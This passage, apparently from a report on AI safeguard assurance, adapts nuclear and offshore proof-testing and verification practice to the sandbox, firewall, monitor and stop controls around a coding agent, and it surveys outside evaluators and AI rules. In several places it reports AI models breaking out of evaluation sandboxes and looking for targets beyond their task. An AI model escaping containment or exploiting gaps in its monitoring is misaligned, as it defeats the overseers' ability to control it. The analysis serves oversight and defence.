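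An adversary may also take advantage of a test. If staff ignore alerts during a weekly drill, an attacker who knows the schedule can strike then. Staff should check each alert against a list of planted cases before dismissing it. The adversary could also be the person doing the maintenance. For critical systems, ONR suggests a "two-person rule", under which nobody works alone. A software company can require a second engineer to approve any command that disables a safeguard. ONR also notes that work on one system can make another more important or more vulnerable, so a site may temporarily need armed guards. The software equivalent might be to pause the agent until the work is finished.

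Tests of dangerous abilities carry a further risk because they can run without the usual safeguards. Like OpenAI's agents in July, the models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the company's public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. The safety of such a test depends on its containment, so somebody has to test the containment first.

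Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model itself look for a way out of its sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. Evaluators should ideally do this inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it escapes. Anthropic also asks them to check that the real task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task often look for targets elsewhere.

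### What software makes easier

Closing a valve to test it wears it slightly and may mean stopping production, whereas a script can try the same forbidden connection a thousand times without wearing anything out. The company can run the script automatically before each of the agent's jobs and start the job only if the connection is blocked. Anthropic similarly wants evaluators to verify that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation.

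Software is also easy to copy, so the company can attack a duplicate of its sandbox with methods too dangerous to try on the live one. The duplicate may not have the same faults, though, because engineers could have changed the live settings since the copy was made. The company therefore still needs to run the harmless tests on the live system.

The greatest advantage of software may be that its records can be reviewed later, whereas no depot could go back and watch every movement of a switch over several months. At Buncefield, the gauge had been sticking for months, and IChemE reports that staff had given up logging the regular faults. Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its evaluations, and when it started its review on 23 July, it identified all three incidents by the next day. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a much larger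 search later brought the number of affected evaluations to four, all built by the same partner.

The transcripts from April had been available for about three months before anyone found the break-ins. Until then, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs finished. During training, human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. A company that automates its tests therefore has to decide who reviews the failures and what that person must do before closing one.

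The company should also store each test result with the version of the safeguard, its settings and the model it was protecting against. Otherwise it may have thousands of passes on file and no way to tell which still apply. The agent should not have permission to edit these records.

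## How often to test, and what should trigger a test

A test result becomes less reliable as it ages. A valve corrodes over years, but engineers may change a firewall or the software around it several times a day, so a test interval that suits a valve can be far too long for software.

### Safeguards that wear out

Unavailability is the share of time in which a safeguard would not work if somebody needed it. Suppose a shut-off valve develops latent failures at a constant rate of λ a year, and staff test it every T years. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT, provided this is small. The failure is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average the valve has been broken for half the interval when the next test reveals it. Multiplying the two gives:

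average unavailability ≈ λT/2

If the valve's failure rate λ is 0.02 a year, or one failure in 50 years, yearly tests give an unavailability of 1 per cent, the border between ONR's Class 2 and Class 3. To reach 0.1 per cent, where Class 1 begins, staff would have to test the valve about every five weeks. In *Examination, Inspection, Maintenance and Testing of items important to Safety* (2023), ONR expects operators to start from the reliability that the safety case claims and set the tests and their frequency to match.

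The formula assumes that demands come at random, that a test takes no time and finds every failure, and that staff repair failures at once. Most tests find only some failures. If a test has coverage C, the remaining failures stay hidden until somebody overhauls the valve completely, say every L years:

unavailability ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

With a coverage of 70 per cent and an overhaul every ten years, the first term is 0.7 per cent and the second is 3 per cent, for a total of 3.7 per cent. An operator who forgot about coverage would claim 1 per cent. The table shows the effect of three possible improvements.

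| Improvement | Unavailability |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| Test monthly instead of yearly | 3.1% |
| Overhaul every five years instead of ten | 2.2% |
| Raise coverage from 70% to 90% | 1.9% |

Testing twelve times as often helps least, because most of the unavailability comes from failures that the test cannot find. ONR wants tests to prove the complete system and the reliability analysis to reflect the testing that staff actually carry out. If nobody can test the system end to end, the operator has to justify testing it in parts and show how the results fit together.

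Testing can also do harm by taking the safeguard out of service. If each test does so for a time τ, and coverage is complete, the total is:

unavailability ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

A longer interval increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where λ/2 = τ/T², which gives a best interval of √(2τ/λ). For the valve and a four-hour test, this is about 78 days, with an unavailability of 0.43 per cent. Weekly tests would raise the unavailability to 2.4 per cent, compared with 1.05 per cent for yearly tests, because the valve would be out of service for four hours every week. The operator can avoid this loss of protection by stopping the plant during the test. If the plant keeps running, ONR expects the operator to justify that and to analyse whether the test itself could start a fault.

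When two valves back each other up, staff can test both on the same day or stagger the tests. If the valves fail independently, the average chance that both are down is λ²T²/3 with same-day testing. Testing them half an interval apart lowers it to 5λ²T²/24, about 38 per cent less. Staggering also helps with shared faults, because staff test one valve or the other every half interval. Such a fault then lasts half as long, provided that staff who find it in one valve check the other. ONR tells its inspectors to confirm that any staggering in the safety case also appears in the maintenance schedule.

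### Safeguards that changes break

Suppose engineers make 20 changes a day to the software and settings that the coding agent's firewall depends on, and each change has a 1 in 2,000 chance of silently disabling the firewall. These illustrative figures give a failure rate of 0.01 a day, or one failure every 100 days on average, about 180 times the valve's rate.

With monthly tests, λT is 0.3, which is too large for the simple formula. It would count new faults in a firewall that is already down. The chance that the firewall still works t days after a passed test is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the interval gives a more exact version:

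unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

| Test interval | Unavailability | Time down in a year | Agent runs since the last pass, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14% | About 50 days | About 8,600 |
| 1 day | 0.5% | About 44 hours | About 290 |
| 10 minutes | 0.0035% | About 18 minutes | About 2 |

The last column is based on the coding agent's 2,000 runs a week. When a test fails, staff have to check what the agent did since the last passed test, and nobody will carefully read the 8,600 transcripts from a month of runs.

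The table assumes that changes are spread evenly through the day and are equally risky, that no later change repairs the fault by chance, and that staff repair it as soon as a test finds it. It also assumes that the test has full coverage and doesn't interrupt protection. Frequent tests need to meet that last condition because even short interruptions add up. If the script switched off blocking for ten seconds each time, running it every ten minutes would leave the firewall down for 1.7 per cent of the time. The best interval would then be about 3.7 hours, with an unavailability of 0.15 per cent.

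### How long a hole stays open

Unavailability is the chance that a safeguard fails on a single demand at a random time, but an agent may create many demands. Suppose a faulty program inside the sandbox tries a forbidden address every hour. With daily tests, a hole in the firewall stays open for 12 hours on average, and the chance that at least one attempt gets through before the next test is 98 per cent. With tests every ten minutes, the chance is about one in 12. If a hole appears every 100 days, there will be between three and four leaks a year with daily tests, and about one every three years with ten-minute tests.

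A company should compare the test interval with the time to harm as well as with a target for unavailability. In the earlier example, the agent needed an hour to do serious damage. Testing every ten minutes, with an automatic stop if a test fails, fits within that hour. Daily testing is too infrequent, even though an unavailability of 0.5 per cent may seem acceptable.

### Change triggers

Testing a change before it goes live is better than waiting for the next scheduled test, because the faults it finds never reach the live system. Suppose nine-tenths of the changes to the firewall go through a release process that tests them. If the process catches every disabling fault, the failure rate on the live system falls to 0.001 a day, and daily tests give an unavailability of 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. The remaining tenth might include emergency edits, updates by a cloud provider and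 changes at a package site. The company doesn't control all of these, so it still needs scheduled tests.

For the coding agent, the main change triggers are:

- a new model or version, for the agent or for its monitor
- a new tool, permission or connected service
- altered settings in the sandbox, the firewall, the identity system or the monitor
- a new kind of work, such as database maintenance instead of bug fixes
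- a newly published attack, or an incident at another company that uses similar safeguards
- maintenance, a failed test, or an event that put a safeguard under strain
- new reviewers or a new on-call team

The company can try forbidden connections after every change, but it needs to repeat the monitor's planted cases only when a change could affect detection. A long attack on a copy of the sandbox is worthwhile when the company introduces a new model, but not when it corrects a spelling mistake in a log message.

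The company also has to notice when a trigger occurs. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the company can ask for a fixed version, record which version answers each request, and pause the agent if the version changes unexpectedly. A program can compare the company's own live settings with the approved ones every few minutes.

OpenAI has begun to use triggers of this kind in training. Its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express, they also recommend repeatedly attacking the containment with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. This helps because a company can test a sandbox only with models it already has, and a recent checkpoint is the closest available substitute for the finished model.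 OpenAI says each such test first needs its own safety analysis. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so a company that uses a coding agent has to work out its own equivalent.

Raj reports that OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents. Changes to the job need to trigger a new review of its safety case. If researchers later give the job a new tool, for example, the approved safety case may no longer describe the job accurately.

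Changes to the tests need control too. ONR treats a change to a test or its interval as a modification to the plant, and the justification required depends on how important the equipment is. Without such a rule, a software team could save computing costs by running a test daily instead of every ten minutes, and multiply the unavailability by 144. ONR also expects operators to prevent backlogs, which is harder for tests that need people than for automated tests.

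### Calendars already in use

In information security, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, a 2011 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves the frequency of testing to each system's owner. Its criteria include how often a control changes, how much harm its failure would do, whether it performs a critical function, whether it has known weaknesses, how much risk the organisation accepts, and information about threats and vulnerabilities. The formulas lead to much the same advice, since frequent changes raise λ and a critical function calls for lower unavailability.

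NIST leaves each organisation to convert these criteria into days or hours. *CA-7 Continuous Monitoring*, an entry in its catalogue of security controls, has blanks for the frequencies. NIST (2011) uses "continuous" to mean assessment frequent enough to support decisions based on risk, not assessment without pause. This flexibility is sensible for a guide that covers thousands of different systems, but it allows a careless owner to set every frequency to yearly.

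Other schemes set minimum intervals:

- FedRAMP approves cloud services for US government agencies. On its traditional route, assessors test a set of core controls every year and the rest over three years. Its newer route, FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, relies much more on automated validation, with checks days apart instead of a year.
- PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. Companies that separate card data from the rest of their network have to test that separation by attacking it. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires this at least yearly, or every six months for service providers, and after any change to the separation.
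- The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions. Firms that regulators select must also let testers imitate real attackers against live systems, normally at least every three years.
- AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that dates from 2025, calls for outside testing every three months.

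These schemes are subject to revision, so a company that has to follow one should check the edition in force.

The PCI DSS rule is the closest match for the coding agent's firewall, because it requires tests both on a schedule and after changes. But if the firewall's settings changed 20 times a day, "after any change" would require 20 attacks a day, which would only be feasible with automatic tests. With only a yearly test, the firewall in the example would be down about 73 per cent of the time. A yearly attack by skilled people is still worth adding, because they may find faults that no script covers.

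AI developers also schedule reviews of their safety documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. A company could copy these useful triggers, but reviewing a report doesn't replace a proof test, because the report can be up to date while the safeguard it describes is switched off.

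### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* in 2025. The document concerns people who try to use a model for harm, for example by getting a chatbot to help them make a weapon. It has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under which assumptions.
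2. Describe the safeguards that are meant to achieve it.
3. Collect and document evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to assess them after deployment.
5. Judge whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

The first three steps resemble a safety function, a list of safeguards and their test results. In the fourth, the developer decides in advance how often to repeat the assessment, what should prompt an extra one, and what to do if the safeguards no longer meet the requirement. A new way of getting around a filter or a more capable model could prompt an extra assessment.

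The last step covers the plan as well as the evidence, so good results from before launch are not enough. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards can become less effective as attackers develop new methods, and suggests tracking how well detection works, how sophisticated attacks are becoming and how often interventions succeed. For the coding agent, a rise in sophisticated attacks could trigger a new test even if every safeguard had passed the day before.

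The steps also apply to agents, with one addition. They address misuse by people, so "against whom" in step 1 means people with certain skills and resources. For the coding agent, the company should also include the agent itself, with the abilities of its current model. When the model changes, step 1 changes too, and the company has to repeat the other steps.

### Why fast tests need slow inspections

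A script that runs every ten minutes tests the firewall more than 50,000 times a year, but repeating the same requests does not let it detect more kinds of fault. The faults it can't detect remain until a slower inspection finds them. The next table uses the same failure rate as before and assumes that the slower inspection finds every fault.

| Coverage of the ten-minute script | Unavailability with an inspection every 90 days | Unavailability with an inspection every week |
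|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0035% | 0.0035% |
| 99% | 0.45% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 0.35% |
| 70% | 12% | 1.0% |

At 70 per cent coverage, running the script every ten minutes instead of every hour makes almost no difference. The company could inspect more often, but skilled inspectors are scarce. It will usually do better by adding a check to the script for each fault an inspector finds. If an inspector discovers that code can leave the sandbox through a log server, the script should try that route from then on. This raises coverage for the rest of the year and lets the inspectors spend their time on something new.

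Nobody has a list of every possible fault, so the scripts' true coverage is unknown, but an inspection gives a rough estimate. If scripts found eight disabling faults in a year and inspectors found two more, the scripts' coverage was at most about 80 per cent. It was lower if there were other faults that both missed.

A slow inspection also includes checking whether the tests are the right ones. ITPro reports that Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, will examine the company's own alignment evaluations for gaps and possible improvements. Someone inspecting the coding agent's safeguards could similarly read the test scripts before running them and look for escape routes the scripts don't cover.

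Inspectors need time, information and access to test safeguards well. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, for instance by raising request limits. The aim is a cautious estimate of the risk. For an agent's sandbox, inspectors should see the configuration and source code, as OpenAI's red-teaming models did.

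Testers cannot examine all of the agent's 2,000 weekly runs, so they need a sample. NIST warns that a sample may miss variation in the full set, and advises covering each type of object with enough examples to reflect the differences within that type. For the coding agent, this means choosing runs from every kind of work and every sandbox configuration.

### What to do when a test fails

A team should decide this before the first failure, because afterwards there will be pressure to keep the agent running. OpenAI's response to the July incident shows how disruptive strict action can be. In August, OpenAI kept many jobs on its Astra models paused until their environments met the new security standard, and it moved safety research to the new environments first. According to Help Net Security, the higher standards caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to check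 its safeguards before restarting its largest planned training run. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

A company with a coding agent can usually respond to a failed test in minutes by pausing the agent, restoring the last configuration that passed, and testing again. It should then review the agent's runs since the last passed test. If the faulty safeguard is a supporting one, the agent may be able to keep running with fewer permissions in the meantime.

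Staff should not simply repeat a failed test until it passes. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of cases has about a one-in-five chance of catching all 30 planted cases. If staff run the test five times with fresh cases, the chance that the monitor passes at least once is about 70 per cent. They should combine the results of every run, unless they have found and repaired the cause of the failure.

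### A schedule for the coding agent

The schedule below applies these ideas to the imaginary company. The intervals and pass marks are judgements based partly on the illustrative figures, and no regulator or standard requires them.

The two network blocks need separate tests, because a forbidden connection from the sandbox fails if either block works, even when the other is broken. The company can test the sandbox's block by checking that its own log records the refusal, and the edge block by trying the connection from a test machine outside the sandbox.

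Staff test the monitor by planting one case a day of each of ten kinds of attack, and treat it as faulty if it misses the same kind two days running. It would take them two days to notice a kind that the monitor always misses, and about six days on average to notice one that it misses half the time. If the monitor misses only 1 per cent of each kind, this rule should raise a false alarm about once every three years.

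| Safeguard | Proof test | Interval | Change triggers | Pass mark | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network blocks | Try forbidden addresses directly and through every permitted service | 10 minutes, with the two blocks staggered | New settings or a new permitted service | Each block refuses and logs every attempt | Pause the agent automatically |
| Access control | Try a forbidden repository and the customer database; compare live rights with approved ones | 1 hour | New token, tool or role | Every attempt fails; no unexplained rights | Cancel the token |
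| Virtual machine | Attack a copy with the strongest model available | 3 months | New agent model; new kernel or hypervisor | No escape within the agreed effort | Return to the last combination that passed, or pause the agent |
| Monitor's log | Write a marked record and look for it in both copies | 10 minutes | Change to logging or storage | The record reaches both within a minute | Pause the agent automatically |
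| Monitor | Plant cases in ordinary activity | 10 a day; 30 of each kind after a change | New model, instructions or kind of work | Daily: no kind missed two days running. After a change: no misses | Restore the previous version, or pause the agent |
| Stop control | Stop a harmless run and everything it started | 1 week | New gateway or identity system | Everything ends within a minute | Pause the agent until repaired |
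| On-call response | Timed drill, sometimes at night | 1 month | New team or paging system | The run ends within an hour of its first forbidden action | Allow runs only while someone is watching |
| Human approval | Plant bad changes that software keeps out of the live product | 20 every 3 months | New reviewers or a heavier workload | Reviewers catch at least 19 | Reduce the workload; release changes gradually |
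| Content filter and trained behaviour | Plant passwords and malicious instructions | 1 month | New model or filter | No worse than the last accepted version | Restore that version |
| All safeguards together | Outside testers try to steal a planted file | 1 year | Major redesign | The file stays inside, or staff stop the attack in time | Repair, then repeat the attack |

The test of human approval is weaker than it looks, because reviewers who miss one bad change in ten would still pass about 39 per cent of the time. Applying the same pass mark to a whole year's results (76 out of 80) lowers that chance to about 9 per cent, so the company should add up the year's results before relying on them.

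Some safeguards in the schedule go unused for months. ONR lets operators test occasionally used equipment before each use instead of on fixed dates, as long as they consider how it might deteriorate in between. That would suit a sandbox that the company creates afresh for each run. But nobody can schedule a test just before an emergency, so the company should include the stop control's emergency credential in the weekly stop test.

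As test records accumulate, they will replace the guesses used to set the test intervals. At 20 changes a day, the company makes about 7,300 a year. If each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of disabling the firewall, the company should expect three or four faults a year. If it finds nine, the chance is probably closer to 1 in 800, and the company should either test more often or find out why its changes go wrong. ONR likewise expects the operator of a nuclear site to check at periodic safety reviews whether the accumulated test results still support the reliability it has claimed.

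## Who should inspect, and with what powers

The company in the example writes its own test scripts, runs them and stores the results. If a script is faulty, or somebody under pressure records a failed test as a pass, the schedule will look complete while a principal safeguard is broken. Somebody outside the team needs to check the tests, and somebody needs the power to act if the company ignores the findings.

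### Testing, checking and oversight

Industries with major hazards divide this work among the operator, an independent inspector and a regulator. The operator tests and repairs its own safeguards. The inspector checks that the operator tests the right things and that the results are correct. The regulator checks that both do their work, and can force the operator to act. Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018), written for the UK offshore industry, uses "assurance" for the operator's own work and "verification" for the independent check of it.

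| Task | UK nuclear site | UK offshore installation | Company with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The operator's qualified staff, under Condition 28 of the site licence | The operator | The team that runs the agent |
| Independent checking | Mostly people inside the operator who do not run the plant | An outside verifier whom the operator appoints | Nobody, unless the company arranges it |
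| Oversight | ONR | Mainly HSE | No regulator with this specific job |

Condition 13 of the nuclear site licence requires the operator to have a nuclear safety committee, with at least one member who is independent of its operations. The committee is less independent than an outside firm, but if the operator intends to reject its advice, it has to tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and give reasons. Under Condition 31, ONR can order the operator to shut down a plant or process. An AI company could copy the committee arrangement by having its security committee report to the board.

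### The offshore verifier

Britain began using outside inspectors on offshore installations in 1971, after the loss of the drilling rig Sea Gem. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) describes how the Department of Energy appointed six certifying authorities to judge whether installations were fit for use. Operators chose one and paid it, and the department audited its work. After the Piper Alpha disaster, verification replaced certification, and the operator became responsible for ensuring its inspector was competent. Even so, the four main verifiers in 2017 had all been certifying authorities.

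The verifier's legal title used to be "independent and competent person". *Modification of the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, from 1996, treated people as independent only if they had no responsibility for the item that might compromise their objectivity and were sufficiently independent of the management system responsible for the item. An engineer who wrote the coding agent's firewall rules would fail this test, and a colleague who reports to the same manager probably would too. The definition did not bar the operator from paying the verifier.

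Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the verifier helps to draw up a written scheme and works to it. The verifier examines the critical elements, tests them where appropriate, reads design documents and looks at work in progress. A report then sets out the examination, the findings and any repairs the verifier recommends. The operator must take appropriate action and record it.

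The verifier also comments on the operator's list of critical elements, and the operator must record any reservation about the list or the scheme. On a production platform, all this must happen before the design is complete. By this standard, an AI company would be very late if it first called in an inspector a week before launch.

The verifier has little direct power, and its opinion matters largely because a regulator may act on it. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* explains that the verifier had no duties under the regulations of that time, because the law placed them on the operator or owner. HSE could still inspect what verifiers did. Today, a verifier who finds the operator breaking the scheme reports this to the operator, which must notify the regulator of any failure that needs immediate action. Potter and Holroyd think a verifier's letter of reservation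 could also oblige the operator to resubmit its safety case, and the operator may not run the installation without an accepted one.

HSE's *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable'* tells inspectors that verifiers need only examine as much evidence as they judge necessary to be confident in the operator's process, though areas of doubt may need more. The script that checks the coding agent's firewall every ten minutes produces more than 50,000 results a year. An inspector could pick 300 recorded passes at random and compare them with the firewall's own log. If all 300 match, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the recorded passes are false.

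Under the same guidance, verification covers suitability as well as maintenance, though some operators had assumed it covered only maintenance. A well-maintained element can still be unsuitable because its design is poor or its performance standard is out of date, so verifiers should review both when knowledge, technology or standards change. For an AI company, a new model should prompt this review.

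### What evaluations of offshore verification found

The evidence for the benefits of verification was weaker than the response to the Macondo accident suggests. The industry body Oil and Gas UK told Parliament after the accident that verification made a similar one less likely in British waters, and the EU later required it across Europe.

*An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, research report RR397 in HSE's series, set out to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those of certification, had it continued. The researchers could not find enough cost data or separate the effect of verification from that of other changes, so they interviewed people in the industry, made a subjective comparison, and recommended improvements to verification. Interviews can identify problems in a process but not how many accidents it prevented.

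An HSE review of offshore safety equipment between 2004 and 2007 concluded that verification was not delivering the expected benefits. HSE then inspected verification across the industry from 2007 to 2010. *Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (HSE, 2012) describes the good practice that inspectors saw, and much of it concerns what happens after the verifier records a finding. Senior managers should follow the findings, set dates for repairs and have a clear route for disputes that nobody lower down can resolve. On large projects, the verifier should report directly to the operator and not just to the contractor.

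HSE also wants operators to tell the verifier about changes and to include the verifier's work in the maintenance plan, so that there is time for it. Operators should check the competence of the team the verifier sends, because a well-known firm may send people who know pumps but not software. Similarly, someone who is good at breaking out of sandboxes may not know how to judge a monitor built on a language model.

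These recommendations are sensible, but the document has no figures on how many operators followed them or whether those operators had fewer failures.

Potter and Holroyd describe a later pilot in which HSE tested a different kind of inspection. A team of specialists read an installation's safety case, verification scheme and inspection reports, looking for two or three possible disasters that the operator seemed to be managing badly. They usually met twice to compare findings, then joined an inspector onshore to question the verifier and the operator. During the offshore inspection that followed, the inspectors asked open-ended questions to find out whether people understood how each barrier prevented a particular accident.

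They looked for what Potter and Holroyd call a "line of sight" from each hazard to the barrier, its performance standard, the operator's tests and the verifier's checks, and concluded that verifiers do not always have one. Without it, a verifier can confirm that everything on the list works but cannot tell whether anything is missing from it.

The drilling rig Interocean 2 sank at about the time of Piper Alpha. The assessment of whether the rig would stay afloat after damage had used generic assumptions about collisions with ships. But the rig sank after its towline failed and shifting cargo tore off deck vents that led to a very large internal space, so checking the collision calculations more carefully would not have helped.

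Potter and Holroyd, who both worked for HSE, say the new approach consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, but they give no counts or comparison group. The pilot deliberately looked for weak spots, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are. Still, the problem it found is easy to imagine at an AI company. An inspector could confirm all of the coding agent's test results and never learn that the agent uses a new package service with its own internet connection.

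### Outsiders inside OpenAI

AI's closest equivalent to offshore verification so far may be a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

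The reviewers found serious weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page private report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. The reviewers expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

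OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. Offshore verification continues for the life of an installation, so the verifier can examine a repair on a later visit, whereas this pilot lasted three weeks. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the review. The findings concern the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so they are poor evidence of how well or badly the current system works.

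The pilot is much better evidence that outsiders can find what a company has missed. METR lists a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and also found new vulnerabilities. Two reviews are a small sample, but each took only one or two people three weeks, which is little effort compared with the harm from that summer's incidents.

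Both reviews depended on an invitation, and that can influence what evaluators write. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged they had weighed the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This is a good argument for giving inspectors a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

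### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed on 12 September 2026 to having them at the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Since then, people have argued about who the evaluators should be and what they should be allowed to see and publish.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this will include testing safeguards as well as models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or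 government sources.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should not belong to AI companies, have other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Accenture therefore appears not to meet the letter's condition on other business.

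The researchers' objection is stronger in AI than it would be offshore, at least until there is a regulator to check the evaluators. Defenders of the choice could point out that offshore operators have always selected and paid their verifiers, but HSE can inspect those verifiers' work, and nobody has an equivalent power over Accenture. Accenture might also pass the 1996 test of independence for any safeguard it had no part in designing or running. But a consultancy that sells services based on Anthropic's models would lose business if it reported that they were unsafe.

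METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In a field this small, unconnected experts may be hard to find, so evaluators should at least publish their connections.

The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. According to The Indian Express, they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. But an engineer will be less open with an evaluator while a colleague from management is listening. METR has proposed letting evaluators interview staff in private. Barring evaluators from working at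 two developers at once would protect secrets but seriously weaken evaluation, because few people can do this work and they learn a lot by comparing companies.

The terms of publication have been harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information rather than approve whole reports. However, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post METR published.

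On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun working with employee-like access.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers of access that the company is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
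| 2 | More information | No approval; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge this | None |
| 3 | Like an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR, with six staff |

METR's team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, cannot see the team's work. These restrictions protect secrets without requiring an observer in the room.

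Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can penalise the bank, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

Even when inspectors have a right to publish, readers may be able to check little of what they report. In November, in work separate from the embedded programme, METR reported on how fast Anthropic is developing its models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then wrote, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help others to speed up, according to his statement as reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

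Secrecy about safeguards is also partly justified, since a detailed account of a hole in a sandbox would help attackers. But a company could still publish which safeguards the inspectors examined, what they could not see, how many serious weaknesses they found and how many repairs they confirmed, because none of that would help an attacker much.

### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outsiders to assess risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. As enacted, it does not require an outside audit, but it lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer breaks its own framework. This may unintentionally reward vague promises, because a developer that promised to test its stop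 control every week could be liable for skipping the tests, while one that promised "appropriate safeguards" would face little risk of a penalty.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is optional, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with duties under the AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For the models that pose the greatest risks, signatories agree to assess whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people could get around them. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. These commitments come closer to an inspection, but the code doesn't set how often a particular sandbox or monitor must be tested.

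President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, on 29 September 2026. The companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but The Indian Express reports that the accord does not specify how to conduct the reviews.

| Rule | Outside inspection | Does it reach individual safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
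| California's Act | Not required | Only if the developer's framework specifies them |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Partly, through assessments of whether they work |
| White House accord | Promised, without details | Not specified |
| UK offshore regulations, for comparison | Required | Yes, through examination and testing by the verifier |

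The AI rules in the table target model developers. None requires anyone to inspect the sandbox the imaginary company has built around its coding agent, so the company has to arrange that inspection itself.

### Powers for the coding agent's inspector

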